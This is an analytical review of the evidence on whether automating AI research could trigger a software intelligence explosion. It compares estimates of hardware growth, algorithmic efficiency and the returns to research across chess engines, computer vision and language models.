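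Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, since people still do or direct a good part of the work in late 2026. Davidson and colleagues also examine research in which some tasks remain bottlenecks, and find that the result still holds if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues agree that this could happen in principle, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

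A more specific objection is that hardware responds slowly because, as Chan and colleagues note, manufacturing and construction usually take years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect those loops to be slower. They also warn that power supply, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit how much compute companies can add. In their statement of the three-channel condition, investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output, with no delay for building factories or power lines.

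Some of these delays have shortened. The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. But a data centre also needs chips and electricity, and even a two-year wait would take up a third of the simulated six years.

Delay does not change whether the feedback loops cross the threshold for accelerating growth. If better chips and higher revenue speed up research enough, growth still accelerates, but only after the chips arrive. Delay is therefore a much stronger objection to the six-year date than to the possibility of an explosion. An acceleration that needed hardware to cross the threshold would also probably be slower, and easier to see coming, than one that ran on software alone.

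### How fast hardware is growing

Growth in the world's AI hardware has slowed since its peak but remains very fast. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Total capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, but if the current trend in sales lasts, that rate will fall towards 2.5-fold, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it.

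There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two chip generations. Nvidia, the largest supplier, had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers were still expanding quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

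Growth in raw computing power may also understate how fast an AI workforce can grow. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the amount of work the world's chips can do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. To the extent that the extra gain comes from better hardware, the relevant K is growing faster than chip specifications suggest. Any part that comes from better software counts toward A.

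AI companies also need this capacity to serve customers, so not all of it is available for research. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware. If companies respond by giving customers a larger share of their chips, the hardware available to their AI researchers will grow more slowly than their total stock.

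Money is likely to become a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. This spending already took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction. Their spending was growing about 70% a year, and chips were becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together suggested that the world's stock of AI processing power would roughly triple again in 2026.

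OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, keeping up that pace would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Keeping up the pace would therefore depend on the economy-wide version of the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, which is much less established than the version within a company.

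If that loop turns out to be weak, hardware growth will slow and the multiplier will apply to a smaller growth rate. Suppose the hardware stock grows twofold a year instead of 3.3-fold. With r at 0.5, the steady growth of effective compute falls from about 11-fold a year to fourfold. With r at 0.8, it falls from about 390-fold to 32-fold.

Epoch AI notes that even if spending stopped rising, the stock of processing power could still grow for years and chips would keep improving. If spending stayed flat and chips continued to become 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would eventually grow by about 30% a year. Effective compute would then grow 1.7-fold a year if r were 0.5, and 3.7-fold if r were 0.8, which is nearly as fast as OpenAI's hardware grew in 2025.

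## How fast algorithms improve and how far the gains depend on scale

Chip sales track the growth of processing power fairly directly, but there is no comparable record for algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of its growth differ by an order of magnitude. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs to its model. Part of the disagreement is about how much of the measured progress came from better ideas and how much came from companies using those ideas in ever larger training runs.

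### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by counting the arithmetic operations needed to bring a language model's pretraining loss down to a fixed level. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

Most of the literature, including *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), concentrates on training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on running efficiency. Training gains may carry over to running costs only in part. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that running cost is proportional to a model's size, which grows with the square root of training compute. A method that cuts training compute fourfold would allow a model half as large, which costs half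 as much to run. Under this rule, 1% more training efficiency adds only 0.5% to the AI workforce, and the feedback is half as strong as if the whole gain carried over. In image recognition, running costs fell about as fast as training costs, which is better than the rule predicts.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more text, although this makes training more expensive. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as would minimise the cost of training. Training costs alone don't show the savings from running these smaller models.

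### The estimates

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to model size and data, and theirs had extra terms for improvement over time. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

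Patel and Han measured algorithmic progress by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

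*The Price of Progress* comes closest to measuring running efficiency. It tracks what customers paid between April 2024 and November 2025 to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of better chips and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the paper uses models with downloadable weights, which any company can host, so competition keeps their prices near cost. It then divides the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for the science test.

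That result comes only from models that offered a better price or a better score than any before them. Across all the downloadable models, the same calculation gives a 1.9-fold improvement a year for mathematics and none for science. The researchers attribute this to many developers optimising for other things, such as speed.

Estimates based on broader measures of capability are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates gains of about sixfold a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains.

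| Source | Level held fixed | Period | Growth of efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests, small training runs | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on hard tests, cost of running | 2024–2025 | About 3-fold |
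| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined scale of many tests | To 2025 | About 6-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of these studies hold pretraining loss fixed, while others hold test scores fixed. Pretraining loss leaves out gains made after pretraining, including those from the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Test scores include those gains, which helps explain why estimates based on them tend to be higher.

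The rate of improvement also depends on the level of performance being measured. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Abilities get cheaper fastest when they have just become possible. AI systems that can do research would be in that position, so their running costs might fall faster than an average suggests. But the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between three- and 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always gives its research to its newest model may therefore be able to run fewer AI researchers, though better ones.

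Observational studies also suffer from selection bias. Ho and colleagues compared models that had already been trained by other developers, who chose the size of each training run partly based on how good their methods were. If developers with better methods settle for smaller runs, the small runs in the data perform unusually well, extra compute seems to matter less than it does, and the estimated share of improvement due to algorithms is too high. If developers instead save their best methods for their largest runs, the estimated share is too low.

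*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill in which correcting for this bias might cut Ho and colleagues' total gain over eleven years by about a factor of ten. That would lower the annual gain only from 2.8-fold to about 2.3-fold.

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. But researchers outside the big companies can afford only small training runs, and some methods work much better in large ones.

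### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues argue from two sets of experiments that algorithmic progress has no single rate, because the saving from an innovation can depend on how much compute a developer uses.

They first undid the improvements in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the total at this scale was 76-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

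The second set of experiments suggested that the rest of the gains came from changes that save more compute at larger scales, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a mediocre loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gave about 77 times. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

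A second innovation also produced larger gains at scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a paper on the Chinchilla model showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two methods need about the same compute to reach a given performance in the small runs that Kaplan's group studied, but the difference grows in large runs.

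For a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10^22 operations, these results extrapolate to a 3,360-fold total saving in compute since 2012. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total saving might be only 20-fold. Over eleven years, the gains would average 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept increasing their compute and 1.3-fold a year for someone who stayed at the small scale.

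### An example with two methods

Growth in hardware can look like a series of algorithmic discoveries. Suppose an old method needs two units of compute to match a one-unit training run with a new method. Suppose also that each time the new method's run gets ten times larger, the old method needs 20 times as much compute as before to match it. The new method's advantage then doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, even if nobody discovers anything further.

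| Year | Training run with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 100 | 800 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16-fold |

A company adopts the new method in year 1 and makes its training runs ten times larger every year. Measured against the old method, its efficiency doubles every year, although the company has discovered nothing since year 1. With fixed hardware, efficiency would have doubled once and then stayed the same.

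The usual form of a scaling law gives the same result. Let C be the compute in a training run. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). In the table, b/a is 1.3, so the saving grows as C^0.3. If a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale.

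Real training runs have grown fast enough for this to matter. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

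This is a serious problem for estimates of returns that divide efficiency growth by growth in research effort. If part of the measured efficiency growth came from hardware, the estimate is too high for a world where hardware stays fixed.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated from there to training runs many thousands of times larger. The result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's curve falls, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their account also ends in 2023 and does not explain the 6.5-fold difference between their total and that of Ho and colleagues.

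### How much would remain on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the correction using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which had larger totals. Efficiency doubled about every seven months with growing compute, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the arrival of the Transformer.

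The true correction could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale and reaches sevenfold or even 20-fold. The gain from reinforcement learning may also grow with scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this well.

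Davidson accepts that scale-dependence counts against a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress by comparing this year's methods with last year's. They have no reason to use a network from 2012 as a baseline.

In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. Part of this gain comes only from the new methods having more compute. To remove that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold.

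Measured in doublings, the corrected gain is about a quarter smaller. The reduction is less than that if companies make the comparison every few months, since their training runs grow less in between. Davidson is guessing about what companies do, though, and asks them to publish the figures. A reduction of a quarter also matters near the threshold, where it would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. And the reply doesn't apply to published estimates that cover a decade and start from an old baseline.

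The correction also assumes that researchers would have found the 2026 methods without the additional compute. Gundlach and colleagues doubt this. An innovation that helps only in large training runs may look useless in small ones, so researchers with limited hardware could test it and discard it. Forethought suggests thinking of each scale as opening a new pool of possible innovations, which researchers gradually use up, so that no new pools would open if hardware stopped growing.

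But Forethought notes that this picture can also favour an explosion. Past progress at a fixed scale would be weak evidence of how much is left to find at today's scale. Companies have reached that scale only recently, and AI researchers might discover a great deal there before they needed more hardware.

There is also direct evidence of progress at a fixed scale. Patel and Han found a 44-fold gain at just 10^19 operations over the six years from 2019, after the Transformer had arrived. Most of the gain came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test experimentally. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a developer that reached frontier performance without frontier compute.

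The gains from data may not last at larger scales. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think their experiment undervalues improvements to the models themselves, many of which made larger training runs possible. But choosing data mostly involves trying things and measuring the results, which automated researchers might do very well.

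### OpenAI's loss record

The best evidence about progress inside an AI company comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki considers pretraining the main source of a model's intelligence and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a perplexity of four means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options.

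*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

One might expect to see this early in a software intelligence explosion, but it has other possible explanations. If a single scaling law describes all the models, the growth rate of effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining must have risen at least sevenfold, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. Effective compute is K times A, so larger training runs, better algorithms or both could have caused the rise, and the record doesn't show which.

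Larger training runs probably played a part. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model at the turning point similarly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also has the highest estimated training compute of any model in the data Our World in Data presents.

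If gw is right, the fall in loss since February partly reflects progress made in earlier years. Spreading the fall over the two preceding years as well gives an average of about 0.06 a year. That is still between two and three times the earlier pace, but some of the fall came from hardware.

The measurement may be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's sample of text was small and that the company changed how its models split text into pieces during the period. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Since the sample consists of code, a larger share of code in the training data could also have lowered the loss without a similar gain on other kinds of text.

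Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of what finished models can do show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which loss does not capture.

A sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress, even if real, would not be enough to determine r, which compares progress with the research effort behind it. If OpenAI's effective research workforce grew fast enough in 2026, progress could have accelerated this much with r well below 1. To estimate returns from the record, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each model and how much human and AI research went into its methods.

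### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the data but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The difference in capability between models with similar loss can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

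These comparisons show that capabilities can improve a lot while loss stays flat, as happened at OpenAI before 2026, so efficiency estimates based on loss can miss much of the progress. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, and reasoning models cost more to run, so not all of the extra points are efficiency gains.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times that figure. If progress depended mainly on ever larger training runs, Anthropic could hardly have stayed at the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations. This is probably the strongest evidence against a large correction for scale, and it comes from models too recent to be in Gundlach and colleagues'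 data.

This is still weaker evidence than a measurement at a fixed scale. 10^26 is an upper limit, and Anthropic's training runs could have grown a good deal while staying below it. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it has roughly quadrupled each year. The company may have found its better algorithms by running experiments on a rapidly growing supply of hardware, even if the final training runs were modest.

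## Estimates of the returns to software research

Estimates of r compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. For software, the central estimates run from 0.8 to about 4, and most of their uncertainty ranges include the threshold of 1. The estimates are based on less data than one would expect given how many there are, and a reasonable change in how researchers measure progress or effort can move an estimate across the threshold.

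### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method relies on steady growth. In the standard model, λ times the growth rate of research effort (g_R) then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency (g_A), so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, each doubles 1.58 times a year, so r is 1.58/1.58 = 1. If effort tripled while efficiency grew ninefold, efficiency would double twice as often as effort, and r would be 2.

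The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) used a close variant of this method for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Their own estimate of r was 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much cumulative research as the one before.

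Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho refitted the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got 0.25. They also found that productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that it was hard to tell from the data whether one affected the other. A model in which research effort had no effect on productivity did not fit significantly worse. Accepting the figure of 0.32 therefore requires other reasons to believe that more researchers caused the growth.

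The ratio can also be misleading when growth is not steady. For example, a new team of constant size may improve its software for years. Because its effort is not growing, dividing by the growth of effort would give an infinite r, even if each improvement took longer than the last.

### The chess engine

Stockfish, a free chess program, has the most detailed record of software research. Its developers test each proposed change on a system called Fishtest and measure how much each new version improves the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so the researchers could convert ratings into algorithmic efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

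The 255 measurements of efficiency were enough to fit the full model instead of relying on a ratio. The fit allowed for sudden jumps, such as one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data do not rule out r above 1.

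The simple ratio of efficiency growth (55% a year) to testing growth (23% a year) is 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Using this ratio attributes all the improvement to growth in testing, but the model implies that Stockfish would have kept improving for years without that growth.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess than on any other field because chess has the best data. The chess data also measure how much computing power software needs to run, which determines how many AI researchers can run on fixed hardware. But chess programs are very different from language models. Developers may also run more tests when they have more promising ideas, in which case the estimate would confuse the effect of their effort with the effect of having better ideas to test. Tests also use computing power, so the estimate does not show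 what programmers could have achieved without more of it.

### Fields with a single growth rate

For other fields, *Estimating Idea Production* had only an average rate of progress over several years. It measured effort as the number of people who had published papers on the subject, taken from the OpenAlex database.

The researchers estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their starting range was about 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1. For computer vision, one growth rate narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 2.4, with a median of 1.4. The medians were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits.

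One number could narrow the range so much partly because of a starting assumption that efficiency and effort typically grow together at steady rates, which is the condition for the simple ratio to equal r. The results are therefore close to that ratio, which was 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. With only one observation per field, the researchers could not check the assumption, but they could check it in chess, where it was badly wrong.

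The highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions simultaneously. Its range, 1.3 to 6.9, is the only one of the four entirely above 1. But the researchers inferred the rate of progress from one sentence in another paper's abstract, which says better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

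Eth and Davidson made an even rougher estimate for algorithms in general in their Forethought report. The median family of algorithms had improved by 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7% a year since 1970. Together, these rates suggest an r of about 4, a figure they advise readers to be especially cautious about. Close to half of the families had hardly improved, so returns in some fields may be near zero. Researchers are also more likely to estimate r in fields with enough progress to measure, which could make software look more promising than it is.

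### Language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models for Epoch AI. They compared the growth of training efficiency, about threefold a year, with the number of papers on deep learning for language, and estimated r at 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate for computer vision was 1.26.

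| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | US economy, same data | Same | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
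| *Estimating Idea Production* | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | About 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
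| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software on fixed hardware | Adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |

Several of these rows rely on the same evidence, so agreement between them adds little support for the values they share. Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from the 1.4 for computer vision in *Estimating Idea Production*. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes its value of 1.25 for software from the same paper.

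### Counting progress and effort differently

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate uses data on one company, OpenAI, between late 2022 and 2025 instead of paper counts. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 0.85 and 1.3. Training efficiency grew threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1.

If staff are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85 = 1.29. But OpenAI's researchers also had far more compute for experiments each year. Companies spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on people. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should reflect its contribution to research, so Ho and Whitfill weight the growth rates of compute and staff by these shares. This gives research effort a growth rate of 1.15 a year and lowers r to 1.1/1.15 = 0.96.

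Efficiency growth is just as important. Because r is proportional to it, halving measured progress would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95. The same calculation for OpenAI gives the following values at different rates of progress.

| Growth of efficiency per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (half the measured rate) | 0.65 | 0.48 |
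| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 |

The bottom row is also a serious possibility. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, and says this should raise estimates of r several-fold. The ratio method gives a smaller increase, because going from threefold to tenfold a year only slightly more than doubles the growth rate. Ho also thinks the existing estimates could be drastically too high, since part of the measured progress probably came from larger training runs instead of research.

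In an explosion on fixed hardware, compute for experiments would stop growing, and only labour, a third of the research input, would grow. Neither column accounts for this, so Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one third, which reduces 0.96 to 0.32, 1.26 to 0.42 and 1.89 to 0.63, all well below the threshold. On the OpenAI figures, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for r to stay above 1 after this correction. The size of the correction depends on how easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure directly.

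### Missing researchers

The OpenAI calculation leaves out research done elsewhere, which the company uses constantly. Modern language models, for example, contain "residual connections", which owe much to work on computer vision. A count of papers about language also leaves out that work.

Ho and Whitfill expect this omission to make the estimate of r too low, because staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If outsiders did half the relevant work and their number stayed constant, effort would have grown half as fast as OpenAI's staff, and the staff-only estimate would double to 2.6. The size of the correction is unclear, since many outside ideas may not work in the largest models.

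It is similarly hard to decide whose research to count. Research effort on chess programs could mean the people who work on the best ones or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster while a field is young, because it starts from a smaller number, which lowers the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues abandoned some case studies because of this problem. They had good data on the falling price of light but did not know how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it.

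Estimates that use recent staff numbers err in the opposite direction, and will be too high unless they correct for the help staff get from AI. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculates that, if the code was of similar quality, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Suppose a company's staff grew 2.3-fold in a year while AI doubled what each person could do. Its labour input would have grown 4.7-fold. If efficiency tripled over that year, r would be 0.71, rather than the 1.29 calculated from staff numbers alone.

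The estimates also do not quite measure the progress that drives the feedback loop. Those for computer vision and language models measure training efficiency, and the one for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a system needs. If the compute needed to run a model falls only with the square root of the compute needed to train it, as one rule of thumb suggests, an r of 1.4 for training becomes 0.7 for the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. The lower figure leaves out any gain in each researcher's ability.

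### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for most of these problems. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
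| Training runs reach no new scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden first estimate how many doublings of the AI workforce would be as useful as training the same workforce with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, which doubles r. They then multiply r by 1.45 to account for the benefits of fine-tuning, better prompts and the programs around a model.

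Davidson and Houlden then reduce r by a quarter because the compute for experiments would stop growing, a much smaller cut than Ho and Whitfill's two thirds. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the hardware, so companies have not been able to run more such experiments each year, and these experiments cannot explain much of the past growth. Improvements made after pretraining also need less compute to test.

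Davidson and Houlden next multiply r by 9/16 to account for discoveries that depended on larger hardware. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed.

Finally, they assume that software can still improve by about ten orders of magnitude, and that r will fall by the same amount with each one until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress up to 2030 uses about three of the ten, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2.

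The steps are reasonable, but several depend heavily on judgement, and the result is close enough to 1 that any of the larger steps can determine which side of 1 it falls on. Without the first step, the result is about 0.6. Using the productivity studies' figure of 2.5 gives 1.5. If Ho and Whitfill's reduction for experiments is right, the result is about 0.5.

There is especially little evidence for the first step. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, and that there is hardly any data on whether making researchers twice as clever is worth as much as having twice as many of them. In an earlier report, Eth and Davidson made similar corrections and arrived at a range of 1 to 4 for software today, or 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed.

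Davidson and Houlden set the range around their estimate by hand, from a third of the median to three times the median. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of it lies above 1. Their statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate follows from these choices. With a median of 0.9 and the same width, the probability would be 45%. They say they have little confidence in the specific numbers.

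### Experiments instead of history

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical work on the same records will settle the question. The standard model was designed for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times within a few years, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the model. The model also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits the effect of extra researchers, but this version is harder to estimate.

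They propose several experiments:

- Separate the gains from better training data from the gains from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most progress came from data.
- Give different researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they improve an algorithm. This would show how far progress depends on experiments.
- Test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from cheap experiments.

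Only a few companies could run these experiments at the largest scale, because doing so requires enough hardware for a frontier training run. Better data would also not help much if the model used to interpret them were wrong.

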